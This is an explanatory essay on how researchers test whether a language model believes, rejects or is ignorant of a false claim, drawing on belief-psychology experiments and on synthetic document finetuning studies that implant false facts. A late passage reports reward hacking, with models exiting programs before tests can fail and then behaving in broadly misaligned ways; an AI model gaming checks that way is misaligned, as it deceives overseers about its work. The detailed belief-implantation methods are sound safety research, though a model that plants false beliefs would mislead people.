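# Can a Language Model Know a Claim Is False Without Coming to Believe It?

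## What it means to know that a claim is false

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text will continue. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, and it learns facts about the world by learning to predict that writing. It also learns a good deal that is untrue, because people write down myths, outdated science, lies and novels, as well as corrections of one another's mistakes. A useful model has to know many of these falsehoods. For example, it could hardly warn a cook about a common error it had never encountered. The same is true of people. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) write in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* that thinking systems "must possess, but must not deploy, a wide range of false information".

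Two groups of AI researchers have a practical interest in how a model can know a claim is false without believing it. One group wants to give models false beliefs on purpose, because controlling what a model believes could help keep it safe. The other wants to train models on false or harmful text without the model absorbing what the text teaches. Both need to know what a model believes after it has been trained on something untrue.

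### Five states toward one claim

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false claims in language models, including "cakes are baked at 450°F" (the usual temperature is 350°F). This claim is a good example because it sounds plausible and has consequences for recipes, oven settings and kitchen safety.

A model is *ignorant* of the claim if it has never seen it or has retained nothing of it. Ignorance can look like knowledge because the model can work out an answer when asked. For example, a model that has learned that cakes bake at 350°F will answer "no" when asked whether they bake at 450°F, even if it has never seen 450°F mentioned in this context.

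*Belief* means that the model uses the claim as true across direct answers, reasoning and tasks, and maintains it when challenged. For example, it writes the claimed 450°F into code for a smart oven even when no one has mentioned the claim. The word describes what the model does and how it processes the claim, and leaves open whether the model experiences believing.

*Rejection*, or the known-false state, means that a model can identify a claim and recall its details, but treats the claim as false wherever that matters. For example, if someone had invented a baking institute that recommends 450°F, a model in this state could name the institute and describe its reasons, but would still set the oven to 350°F.

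In *pretence*, the model adopts the claim for a purpose, such as playing a baker in a story where ovens run hot, and can drop it when the story ends. In *assertion without belief*, the model answers a plain question with 450°F, outside any story, while something else in its behaviour or internal processing still treats 350°F as correct. It may give that answer because training rewarded it or because the user obviously wants to hear it. Slocum and colleagues raise a related worry when they ask whether an implanted claim is more than "mere parroting".

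How often a model mentions a claim is separate from whether it believes the claim. After a thousand warnings against 450°F, a model might mention that temperature at every opportunity and reject it each time.

### Content and attitude

A person can believe, doubt, imagine or suppose for the sake of argument that cakes bake at 450°F. These states have the same content, the meaning of "cakes bake at 450°F", but differ in attitude, the stance the person takes toward that content. Philosophers disagree about how sharp the boundaries between attitudes are. Bergamaschi Ganapini defends a way to distinguish belief from imagination, acceptance and supposition, and notes that Schwitzgebel and Schellenberg regard belief as a vague notion on a continuum with neighbouring attitudes.

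A model has to understand a claim's content to reject it, just as it does to believe it. To reject 450°F, it has to distinguish that temperature from 250°F and 500°F, recognise it in a paraphrase, and see which recipes depend on it. A model that forgot the claim would no longer risk believing it, but would also be unable to correct it.

Rejecting a claim differs from believing its negation, though the two go together for a consistent thinker. Peters (2017), in *On the Automaticity and Ethics of Belief*, observes that whoever rejects a claim ends up believing that the claim is false. That is a belief about a claim, whereas "cakes do not bake at 450°F" is a belief about cakes, which someone can hold without ever having heard anyone recommend 450°F.

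Memory can also replace the rejection of a claim with a belief in its negation. In the Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false?*, memory researcher Lisa Fazio gives the example of people who learn that "Amy is liberal" is false. They tend to remember that Amy is conservative, rather than the original statement with a "false" label on it. Similarly, a model that read a debunking of the 450°F baking claim might retain only 350°F. It would answer correctly but would no longer hold 450°F as a claim it knows to be false. Rejecting a claim therefore requires both believing its negation and having some memory of the claim itself.

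### Descartes, Spinoza and the experiments

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a mind can understand a claim before accepting or rejecting it. René Descartes thought that people first understand an idea and then accept or reject it. Baruch Spinoza thought that understanding an idea already involves accepting it, so anyone who finds it false has to undo that acceptance.

Gilbert and colleagues explained the difference with a library. A Cartesian librarian pastes a red tag on every work of fiction and a blue tag on every work of fact, and a book with no tag is merely unread. A Spinozan librarian tags only the fiction. This saves labour, but a novel that reaches the shelf untagged passes for fact. (The modern theory goes further than its namesake did. Lin, in *Affirmation, Judgment, and Epistemic Theodicy in Descartes and Spinoza*, finds difficulties in Spinoza's own argument that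 the mind affirms every idea, and Peters points out that Spinoza drew no line between conscious and unconscious acceptance.)

Both librarians produce the same sorted shelves if they have enough time, so Gilbert and colleagues tested what happens when people are interrupted. In their first experiment, 35 students read sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor", supposedly translated from Hopi, a Native American language. After most sentences, the word "true" or "false" appeared. On some trials a tone sounded three quarters of a second later, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. In a later test, interruption made no real difference to how often students correctly identified true sentences (55% without it, 58% with it), but it lowered the figure for false sentences from 55% to 35%. Students mistook false sentences for true ones 21% of the time without interruption and 33%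 with it, a rise that narrowly missed the usual threshold of statistical significance.

The second experiment tested whether a warning helps. Women watched videos of smiling men and learned, either before or after each face, whether the man's happiness was real or faked. Interruption cut correct identification of the faked faces from 65% to 35% but did not affect identification of the sincere ones, and it made no difference whether the warning came first. This is thin evidence for such a strong conclusion, because the analysis covered 18 people, each of whom saw one interrupted face for each combination of label and order.

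The third experiment involved no interruptions. Students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark and later judged statements about it. They had speed-read some of these statements a few seconds earlier, without judging them. Speed-reading a statement first raised their accuracy on true statements from 91.6% to 95.9% and lowered it on false ones from 83.1% to 75.5%.

*You can't not believe everything you read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993) describes an experiment in which participants read crime reports, with false statements marked in red type, and recommended prison sentences. Some also had to search a stream of digits as they read. According to an essay by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on Read the Sequences, participants who only read the reports recommended 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime look worse and 6.03 years when they excused it. Those who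 also searched for digits recommended nearly twice as long a sentence when the false statements made the crime look worse as when they excused it, even though they had seen the red type.

Much of the later work has gone against Spinoza. Peters objects on logical grounds that all these experiments put people under strain, so the results also fit a mind that stays neutral until the strain is too great and only then accepts. Peters also describes an experiment by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) that tested for neutrality directly. Participants saw a face with a statement such as "This person thinks that things turn out for the best", marked as true, marked as false, or not marked at all. They then saw a string of letters for a quarter of a second and had to decide whether it was an English word. They recognised related words such as "optimist" faster after statements marked true than after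 unmarked or false ones. If people accepted whatever they understood, they should have recognised the words as quickly after unmarked statements as after true ones.

The Hopi sentences were an odd choice of material. Learning that a twyrin is not a doctor tells a student almost nothing, so there is little reason to remember it, and nobody has prior beliefs about twyrins. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009) used statements that people already had firm views on, such as "Soft soap is edible", and found that distraction did not lead anyone to accept the false ones. In *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019) repeated the Hopi study with claims about the real world. Their participants mistook false for true more often than true for false when the claims were plausible, and did the reverse when the claims were implausible.

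Another possibility is that people who have forgotten a label guess "true" because most of what they hear is true. Gilbert and colleagues considered this and had some evidence against it, since their students leaned toward "false" on sentences they had never seen. But Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes versus Spinoza*, found that the apparent tendency to believe went away when people could say they were undecided, and Street and Kingstone (2016) found the same for people under load.

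Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, separated memory from guessing with a statistical model. They showed 208 people advertising claims for invented brands, most with a "true" or "false" badge. One group saw mostly true claims and the other mostly false ones. In their model, the chance that someone calls a recognised false claim "true" is

(1 − d) × a × t

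where d is the probability of remembering the badge, a the probability of guessing that there was a badge at all, and t the probability of guessing that it was a "true" one. Memory for the two kinds of badge did not differ significantly in either group. Guessing differed a great deal. If one puts their estimates into the formula, the group that saw mostly true claims mislabels about 13% of recognised false claims as true and 7% of recognised true claims as false. That looks like Spinoza's asymmetry, and guessing produces nearly all of it. In the other group the figures are 8% and 22%.

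The Spinozan view still has some support. *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical* stresses that people use what they take in under cognitive load as premises for further inferences, as they do with beliefs. In *Processing of veracity cues*, Antes, Schwan and Huff (2025) had people read short stories in which the colour of the type marked each sentence as true or false. Readers later mistook false sentences for true ones more often than the reverse, and were about as confident in these errors as in their correct answers. However, the measure did not separate memory from guessing, and the first of the two studies used 30 true sentences and only 10 false ones, which would itself encourage people to guess "true".

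The strict thesis, that nobody can understand a claim without first believing it, looks wrong. But people do sometimes remember a claim and forget that it was labeled false, most easily when the label carried little information and they knew nothing that counted against the claim. Fazio reports a compromise from Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2019), that people tag claims as both true and false, but only when the tag is useful.

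### Weights, activations and probes

None of this transfers directly to a language model, which doesn't store a list of sentences that could be tagged. It has *weights*, billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. *Activations* are the numbers the model computes from its weights and the text it is given, and they change with every word. A claim the model learned in training is somewhere in the weights, while a claim that appears only in a user's message affects only the activations.

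The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Each of the model's layers in turn computes an update from this vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. The running total is called the *residual stream*. Because layers add to the vector instead of replacing it, the same vector could in principle contain both a representation of "cakes, 450°F" and a representation of "false".

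*Finetuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller body of text. It compares the model's predictions with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. A sentence denying that cakes bake at 450°F contains the words of the claim, so finetuning on it makes those words more probable along with the denial.

Changing every weight takes a lot of computing resources, so researchers often use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA). They freeze each chosen weight matrix W and train a small addition to it, called an adapter, so that the model computes with W + BA, where B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. A W with 8,192 rows and columns has about 67 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter has about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. Slocum and colleagues used LoRA for synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model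 on many machine-written documents that all presuppose one claim.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads activations. It multiplies each number in an activation vector h by a coefficient, adds up the products and a constant, and classifies the vector by the sign of the total, w·h + b. Researchers fit the coefficients on examples with known answers, such as plainly true and plainly false statements, and then apply the probe to new ones. A successful probe shows that the activations carry the distinction in a form that is easy to read off, but not that the model uses it. Slocum and colleagues similarly point out that a probe may distinguish implanted claims from genuine knowledge because the training documents had an unusual style, even if the model believes the claims.

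### Three ways to store a false claim

One possibility is that the false claim overwrites the true one. The model in effect has a single entry for cake-baking temperature, and training replaces 350°F with 450°F. It should then answer 450°F in every setting, with no trace of the old figure. Under this hypothesis, rejection is impossible because the entry holds only one value at a time. Training on denials would either install 450°F or leave 350°F in place with no memory of the claim.

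One transcript from Slocum and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the idea that training completely overwrites what a model learned earlier. They had trained a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, to believe that 450°F was the correct temperature. In its reasoning, the model acknowledged that 350°F was common advice but settled on 450°F. It could still produce the old figure, although the training documents may have supplied that figure as a mistake to be corrected.

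The model might instead store the claim with a marker of falsity, as in both libraries. It should then be able to recount the claim in detail and deny it in any setting, and its activations for "450°F" should share something with those for unrelated falsehoods. For example, a probe trained to detect falsehoods about geography should also classify the baking claim as false. The claim could also become separated from its marker. It would then turn into an open question in a Cartesian model and a belief in a Spinozan one.

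The third hypothesis is that the model stores the claim under a context, such as "in that novel, cakes bake at 450°F" or "the baking institute recommends 450°F". *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) uses the term *epistemic frame* for the stance that a model takes toward the nature of what it reads. In one of the paper's frames, the model treats documents as fiction, and in another it treats them as part of an AI safety evaluation. A model that stores claims this way should change its answer with the cues, giving 450°F when asked about the novel and 350°F when asked about a real kitchen. It should have trouble when a question has no cues or misleading ones. A context also doesn't settle whether a claim is true, since novels contain many true sentences about London. To reject the claim, the model must also know that it is false outside the novel.

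More than one of these hypotheses may be true of a model, and it can be hard to tell which. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law (it follows an inverse square law). The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. Storage under a context would explain this, and so would a weak marker that affects the model only when it is looking for mistakes. Overwriting fits less well, unless the model worked out the correct law again from its other knowledge of physics.

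## Designing a test that separates rejection from belief and ignorance

The gravity model gave different answers to different questions, so researchers can't tell from one question whether a model believes a claim, rejects it or doesn't know it. They need several kinds of question and something to compare the answers with. They choose the claims, check what the untrained model says about them, prepare true claims as controls, implant the false ones and question the model. So far they have mostly wanted to know whether a model believes a claim. A test for rejection follows the same steps but also has to show that the model can describe the claim it rejects.

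### Choosing the claims

Slocum and colleagues sorted 24 false claims into four categories, based roughly on how hard they expected each claim to be to implant. Nine are *egregious* claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law. Five are *subtle* claims that sound right but conflict with technical knowledge, such as the claim that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air. Another five concern events *before the knowledge cutoff*, the date at which the model's training data ends. One is that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. The last five concern events *after the cutoff*, so nothing in the training data contradicts them. One is that President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariffs within days of announcing them, before any took effect.

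The cake claim counts as egregious, perhaps because in the full version professional bakers also use frozen butter and add a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract, olive oil, vinegar and boiling water to the batter. These extra details help in a test of rejection because a model is unlikely to guess them.

Claims about invented entities test whether a model remembers that a claim is false better than claims that contradict known facts do. A model that denies that cakes bake at 450°F may just know that they bake at 350°F, but it knows no competing fact about an invented baking institute. If it denies that the institute exists, it has either learned that the institute is fictional or generally doubts unfamiliar names. However, claims about invented entities can't show whether a true belief survived the training.

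Training can also change how readily a model doubts unfamiliar names. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) had models complete the text "Is orrenite real or fictional? It is", and repeated this with other invented names and with real ones. Models trained with SDF on a single false fact became worse at telling invented names from real ones. A test that uses invented entities should therefore include some that never appeared in the training documents, to measure how readily the trained model calls any unfamiliar name real.

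### Baselines and true controls

Slocum and colleagues' claims about events after the training cutoff show why researchers should test the untrained model first. The team reversed newsworthy events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria. Because the real events were surprising, the untrained model often rated the false versions as more plausible and scored high on "belief" in claims that nobody had implanted. It also declined to answer about half of the open-ended questions on these events, compared with a fifth for the trained model, and the scores cover only the questions it answered.

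The probability that the untrained model gives to the false option in a two-way multiple-choice question is a better measure of this starting point than the model's own rating of how plausible the claim is. Slocum and colleagues found that this probability accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between claims in how well SDF worked, on most of their measures. The model's plausibility ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, predicted SDF's success only weakly.

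True counterparts of the false statements help show which effects come from the falsehood and which from the training itself. Sutradhar and Roger wrote one for each of about 10,000 false facts. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models in pairs. One model was trained on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and the other on the same statements with the true capital, in the same order and with the same random seed. They also trained a second truthful model with a different seed to see how often two truthful models disagree by chance.

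In one such pair, the model trained on false capitals scored 4.39 percentage points lower on a general knowledge exam of 14,042 questions than the same model without that training. But it scored only 0.31 points lower than the matching model trained on true capitals, so almost all of the loss came from the extra training itself. Without that second comparison, a few false capitals would have seemed to damage the model's knowledge of algebra and anatomy.

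Another reason to include true claims as controls in a test of rejection is that a model trained on many debunkings might learn to deny whatever its training documents discussed. It would score perfectly on a test made up only of false claims but fail on true ones.

### Implanting the claim

Slocum and colleagues begin SDF by writing a "universe context", a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. It includes background, supporting reasons and consequences. It can also settle awkward questions that the claim raises, such as whether a year would still be the same length if gravity followed an inverse cube law.

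A language model then lists types of document that could mention the claim, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks. It comes up with specific ideas for each type, writes the documents, then criticises and revises them. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens, and costs around $80 per claim.

Slocum and colleagues put a short tag at the start of every document, leave the tag out of the training objective, and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then use rank-64 LoRA adapters to finetune Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on the mixture. They normally train each model on one claim.

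The tag and the web pages are meant to stop the model from mentioning the claim where it has little to do with the question, as models did without them. For example, a model trained on a false story about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, might suggest that someone considering a career in healthcare policy think about Relyvrio. The tag lets the model associate the claim with tagged documents rather than with text in general.

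Slocum and colleagues found that documents worked better when they stated the claim clearly and agreed with the universe context, while looking realistic mattered much less. They also compared 40,000 varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of the universe context. Both made the model give the false answer when asked directly, so direct questions alone would not have shown that the varied documents were much better at getting it to use the claim in other reasoning.

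### Questioning the model

Three of Slocum and colleagues' tests measure *generality*, whether the model uses the claim without a reminder. In *downstream tasks*, the model does a job for which the claim matters, such as writing code for a smart oven. Questions about *causal implications* concern a consequence of the claim, such as the safety rules a commercial bakery needs for hot equipment. *Fermi estimates* are rough calculations several steps removed from the claim. For example, the model estimates how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. That depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

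Other tests measure *robustness*. In one, the researchers tell the model that it was finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In the *self-critique* test, they show it a text consistent with the claim and ask what is false in it. In the *adversarial debate*, a second language model argues against the claim for four turns and points out contradictions.

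A language model acts as judge and decides whether each answer fits the false claim or the truth. Slocum and colleagues discard unclear answers and calculate

belief rate = F / (F + T)

where F is the number of answers that fit the false claim and T the number that fit the truth. If four answers out of ten fit the claim, one fits the truth and five are unclear, the rate is 80%. Sutradhar and Roger divide by all the answers instead, which would give 40%.

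Neither score can detect rejection. For causal implications, Slocum and colleagues even told the judge to count an answer as true if it fits the truth and never mentions the false claim. This is reasonable for detecting belief, but a model with no knowledge of the 450°F claim and one that knows the claim and rejects it would both get a belief rate of zero.

### What SDF did without warnings

When the training documents contained no warning that the claims were false, SDF models applied most of the claims broadly. The models acted on these claims in downstream tasks and reasoned from them in the other two tests of generality, though less reliably when the claims were egregious. The gravity model also adjusted its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Although the training documents were all in English, asking in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean made no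 difference.

Most of the implanted claims also survived a challenge. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. When they told the model that it had been trained on something false, it repeated the false result and called it verified. When they asked it to find the false belief in a text, it disputed only a detail, whether a court had blocked the resulting abortion ban, and not the vote result.

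Longer reasoning didn't help much either, since Qwen3-32B reversed a position it had taken in at most 10% of cases. A web search that returned the true account reduced belief substantially, but one that returned the false account also swayed the untrained model. The reduction may therefore reflect how much models rely on search results more than how weakly they hold implanted claims.

Egregious claims were more fragile, most clearly in the critique test, where the gravity model marked its own inverse cube law as false. The instruction in that test gives the model a hint by saying that the text contains a falsehood, so the model may just pick out the oddest sentence. Researchers could check for this by adding texts whose only error lies elsewhere. If the model still objected to the inverse cube law, the hint would be a less likely explanation for the result.

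### What each state predicts

The table shows how the definitions of the five states apply to the cake claim. In this example, the training documents included the advice about frozen butter and vanilla, and a pretending model is playing a baker who likes hot ovens.

| Test | Ignorance | Belief | Rejection | Pretence | Assertion without belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question: how hot should the oven be? | 350°F | 450°F | 350°F | 450°F in the role, 350°F outside it | 450°F |
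| Recall: what else do advocates of 450°F advise? | Doesn't know, or guesses | Frozen butter and a lot of vanilla, as good advice | The same details, as bad advice | The same details, as the baker's advice | The same details, as good advice |
| Downstream task: program a smart oven | 350°F | 450°F | 350°F | 350°F once the role ends | 350°F, if the task doesn't reward the false answer |
| Causal implications: plan bakery safety | For ordinary ovens | For hotter ovens | For ordinary ovens | For ordinary ovens once the role ends | For ordinary ovens |
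| Fermi estimate: oven maintenance costs | Ordinary wear | Extra wear | Ordinary wear | Ordinary wear once the role ends | Ordinary wear |
| Self-critique: find the error in a 450°F recipe | Marks the temperature | Accepts the temperature | Marks it and recognises the claim | Marks it once the role ends | Probably marks it |
| Debate with an opponent who argues for 350°F | Agrees | Defends 450°F | Agrees | Agrees once the role ends | May give way, or keep repeating 450°F |
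| Debate with an opponent who argues for 450°F | May give way | Agrees | Holds to 350°F and recognises the arguments | Holds to 350°F once the role ends | Agrees aloud |

The last row adds a test to those of Slocum and colleagues. Their debater argues for the truth, so a model that rejects the claim already agrees with the debater. A debater who argues for 450°F would test that rejection harder. This test might also reveal ignorance, because the argument could persuade a model that had not seen it before.

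To detect pretence, researchers have to end the role or give the model a reason to leave it. Slocum and colleagues told an untrained model to pretend that false claims were true. The model gave the false answers to direct questions, but much less often when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. When a false answer would cause real harm, it also abandoned subtle and before-cutoff claims much more than the SDF models did.

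The gravity model doesn't fit any column, because its physics answers fall under belief and its critique falls under rejection. A test with only the physics questions or only the critique would have given a clear but wrong classification.

### Why the model must also remember the claim

The columns for ignorance and rejection are nearly identical, which is why a bare denial can't separate them. Each answer changes the odds that a model rejects a claim, as opposed to being ignorant of it, by the ratio

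P(answer | rejection) / P(answer | ignorance)

If both kinds of model deny the cake claim 98% of the time, the ratio of the two rates is 1, so a denial provides no evidence either way, and repeating the question doesn't change that.

Questions about a claim's details better distinguish a model that remembers the claim from one that is ignorant of it. Suppose researchers ask whether advocates of baking at 450°F use frozen, melted, browned or softened butter, and the correct answer is "frozen". An ignorant model that guesses at random would pick it 25% of the time. If a model that remembers the claim picks it 90% of the time, a correct answer multiplies the odds that the model remembers the claim by 3.6, and five correct answers about independent details multiply them by about 600. Some details are easier to guess than others, so in practice researchers should replace the assumed 25% with the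 untrained model's rate of correct answers.

To show that a model rejects a claim, researchers must see the model both describe the claim accurately and treat it as false in the other tests. Recall alone isn't enough, because a model that believes the claim also remembers the details.

A test that combines the two by asking a model to name a falsehood it has learned should also ask the same question with "true" in place of "false". Slocum and colleagues told SDF models that someone had recently trained them on false information and asked what it was. Some models named the implanted claim, which looks like rejection. But the models named the same claim about as often when told that the information was true. They named it because the training had made it prominent, not because they judged it false.

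Tian and Rizoiu's study of the 2019–20 Australian bushfires shows that a model can also retain only part of a claim. Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over allegedly deliberate fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on the posts and prompted it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. The claim that police had arrested people for arson appeared in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of those 15 answers included the number 183.

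They then varied the number and the wording separately. When the passages said "arrests for arson", the model claimed there had been arrests in 58.3% of answers if the number was 24 and 66.7% if it was 183. When the passages described charges, it never did so with either number. This was only one family of claims, and the results differed a good deal between training runs. Still, scoring each part of the claim separately is better, because a recall test based only on a number would miss a model that had kept the misleading story.

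### When answers and decisions come apart

Tian and Rizoiu also designed a game to measure whether a model acts on what it says. After training eight models on false capitals, they asked each one questions such as "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" They did not tell the models that the answers would decide anything.

The questions were based on a list of eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. Each city had a seven-digit binary code, and each question listed the four cities whose codes had a 1 in a given position. A fixed rule then chose the city whose code was closest to the model's seven answers. Any two codes differ in four places, so a single wrong answer can't change the result. The false capital could beat the true one only if its code matched at least three of the four answers that distinguished them, or matched two and won the tie-break.

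In direct comparisons, the models preferred the false capital to the true one between 95.8% and 100% of the time. In the game, their answers led to the false capital on only 2.7% to 21.3% of boards, though this was still 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more than for their truthful twins. Some models also made many other errors. Gemma-2-9B chose correctly on 61.7% of boards, compared with 88.1% for its twin, but it chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often. Other errors can occur when some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, because the mixture can point to a third city.

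The game slightly exaggerates the gap because its rule doesn't count scattered errors. When Tian and Rizoiu looked at single questions that separated the two capitals, the smallest model favoured the false side on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for truthful models. That is still much less than its 100% on direct questions. The direct questions closely resembled the training sentences, so the model may have learned to finish such sentences without learning much about France.

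A correct direct answer can also be misleading. When trained on half as many false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which false training changed a correct choice to the false capital. Two truthful models differed in this way on only about three boards.

Tian and Rizoiu then tried to correct the models by training them on the true capitals. In one experiment, the corrected models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but when they had to use that fact to make a decision, they chose correctly on only 10.8% of boards, less than the 12.5% expected from picking a card at random. Truthful models that received the same extra training chose correctly on 88.4%.

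The models seem to have lost the ability to answer this kind of question rather than kept believing the false capitals. They chose the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, and they answered "true" about half the time whether or not that was correct. In a test of rejection, decisions that follow the false claim are therefore worth counting separately from other mistakes. However, the result comes from three runs of one model in which false statements had replaced the true ones. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, accuracy was 88.8% before correction and 82.7% after.

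### Do models have beliefs to test?

Some researchers doubt that a language model has definite beliefs. On this view, it has a collection of belief-like tendencies, and different prompts bring out different ones. There may then be no answer to whether the gravity model believes in an inverse cube law, and we could only describe what it does in each setting.

The tests don't require a model to have all-or-nothing beliefs. Slocum and colleagues treat belief as a matter of degree and cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that it makes sense to attribute beliefs to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior. Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" to mean that a model behaves as if it believes. Each column of the table likewise describes a pattern of tendencies. Calling a model's state "rejection" is useful if researchers can use its answers on some rows to predict its answers on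 the others. If they can't, as with the gravity model, it is better to report the results separately.

The objection is more serious when researchers want to predict what a model will do in untested situations. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) studied *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before any test can fail. Models that learn to do this can start to behave badly in unrelated situations. Telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable can prevent this wider bad behavior, so Jose and Stastny tried to implant the same idea before that training with about 56,000 synthetic documents.

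The model passed belief tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues. It spoke favourably of reward hacking, applied the idea in related tasks and defended it in debate. But after it learned to hack, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misaligned behaviour, against 0.25 to 0.36 for those models. A prompt with the same message did protect models that had not seen the documents.

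Documents that linked reward hacking to a particular style of ethical reasoning did influence what a model learned from later training. Jose and Stastny suggest that SDF can add a new association more easily than it can override an old one. The result may not carry over to the cake claim, because they tested one model and "reward hacking is acceptable" is closer to a value judgement than to a fact about ovens. Researchers could still use the approach as another test of rejection, by training the model further on something related, such as recipes from a fictional baker who likes hot ovens, and checking whether it still sets a real oven to 350°F.

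## Showing the model a false claim in the prompt

The simplest way to give a model a false claim is to write it in the prompt. This leaves the weights unchanged, so any effect lasts only while the text is in the context. In a new conversation, the model will again say to bake cakes at 350°F. Prompting is a useful baseline because a method that changes the weights should achieve more than a few paragraphs of text can. Prompting also makes the claim as easy as possible to reject, since the claim is in the context, often with a warning beside it, and the model doesn't have to recall either from training.

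### Persuading the model

To find a persuasive prompt, Slocum and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 20 system prompts (text that comes before the user's first message) that argued for a false claim as convincingly as possible. They tested each prompt by showing the prompted model full descriptions of the true and false worlds and asking which was more likely, then kept the prompt that produced the most belief in the false claim. This worked better than putting the universe context in the system prompt, either alone or with 20 sample exchanges, eight of which gave the false answer.

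The best prompts affected much more than the model's answers to direct questions. Except on egregious claims, the prompted model used the false claims in downstream tasks at a high rate, as the SDF models did. It also reasoned from them in Fermi estimates and when asked about causal implications. Like the SDF models, it gave the false answers in languages other than English.

Prompted models abandoned the false claim under pressure much more readily than SDF models. When Slocum and colleagues told models that they had learned something false and should answer from first principles, belief fell substantially in the prompted models but only slightly in the SDF models. Prompted models also often abandoned the claim during the four-turn debate, while SDF models mostly withstood the same arguments. The debate is probably the better evidence because the debater only offers arguments. In the first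 test, the instruction to disregard what the model was taught conflicts with the system prompt, so a prompted model could switch simply by following the newer instruction.

The team's pretend prompt began "Pretend that the following false fact is true" and told the model to answer every question accordingly. The model complied on direct questions but gave far fewer false answers when told to scrutinise its reasoning. The persuasive prompts produced the same pattern without mentioning pretending. Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompting doesn't change the model's underlying belief, although the standard truth probes discussed later classified most prompted claims as true.

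The effects of prompting and training also don't simply add together. Giving SDF models the persuasive prompt as well raised belief slightly for some plausible claims but lowered it significantly for egregious ones. Perhaps the model checks an inverse cube law when it reads an explicit argument for the law, but doesn't examine a claim it absorbed in training.

### Training a model to believe its prompt

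Sutradhar and Roger tried to make prompted beliefs deeper without training a new model for every claim. They trained one model to treat anything inside a "facts" tag in its system prompt as something it already knew. Each training example put a false fact in the tag, followed by a document that took the fact for granted, and the model learned to predict only the document. The main version used Qwen3-8B, 1,025 false facts and about 500 documents per fact. They added documents about true facts so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign that a claim was false. They also added ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact to keep the model's behavior otherwise normal.

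They then tested the model on false facts it had never seen. A response counted towards the *belief rate* only if it followed the false fact and never named the tag or the prompt as its source, even in the model's reasoning. In one test, the untrained model followed the false fact in 30% of responses, but only 8% of responses did so without citing the prompt. In the other 22%, the model was reporting what the prompt said, which is not the same as believing it.

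On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 0.09 for the untrained model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The same generator wrote both the training and test facts, which probably helped. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 0.16 with 100 training facts to about 0.6 with 4,000. On Fermi estimates and questions about causal implications, the model came close to models trained with SDF on the specific fact, except for events after the knowledge cutoff. It cited the prompt more often in downstream tasks.

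Its beliefs were also weaker under challenge. In one test, a user objected twice, the second time claiming to have checked authoritative references. The untrained model still asserted the false fact in 0.6% of conversations, the trained model in 47%, and SDF models more often than either. Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for chosen behaviour, to train the model to follow the fact without mentioning the tag, and the figure rose to 55%. They point out, however, that the reward could teach a model to hide where a claim came from without strengthening its belief in the claim.

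Results from a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, give a reason to doubt that the method produces belief in general. After training on 1,000 or more facts without the reward, the model had mostly learned to obey the tag. It followed new false facts roughly 90% of the time, but it followed them without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time.

### Hints from sources that deserve no trust

All these prompts are meant to make the model answer as if the claim were true. To study rejection, researchers also need prompts that tell the model not to trust the claim. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave small reasoning models multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)". They ran each question hundreds of times, with and without the hint, to measure how much more often the model chose X when it saw the hint.

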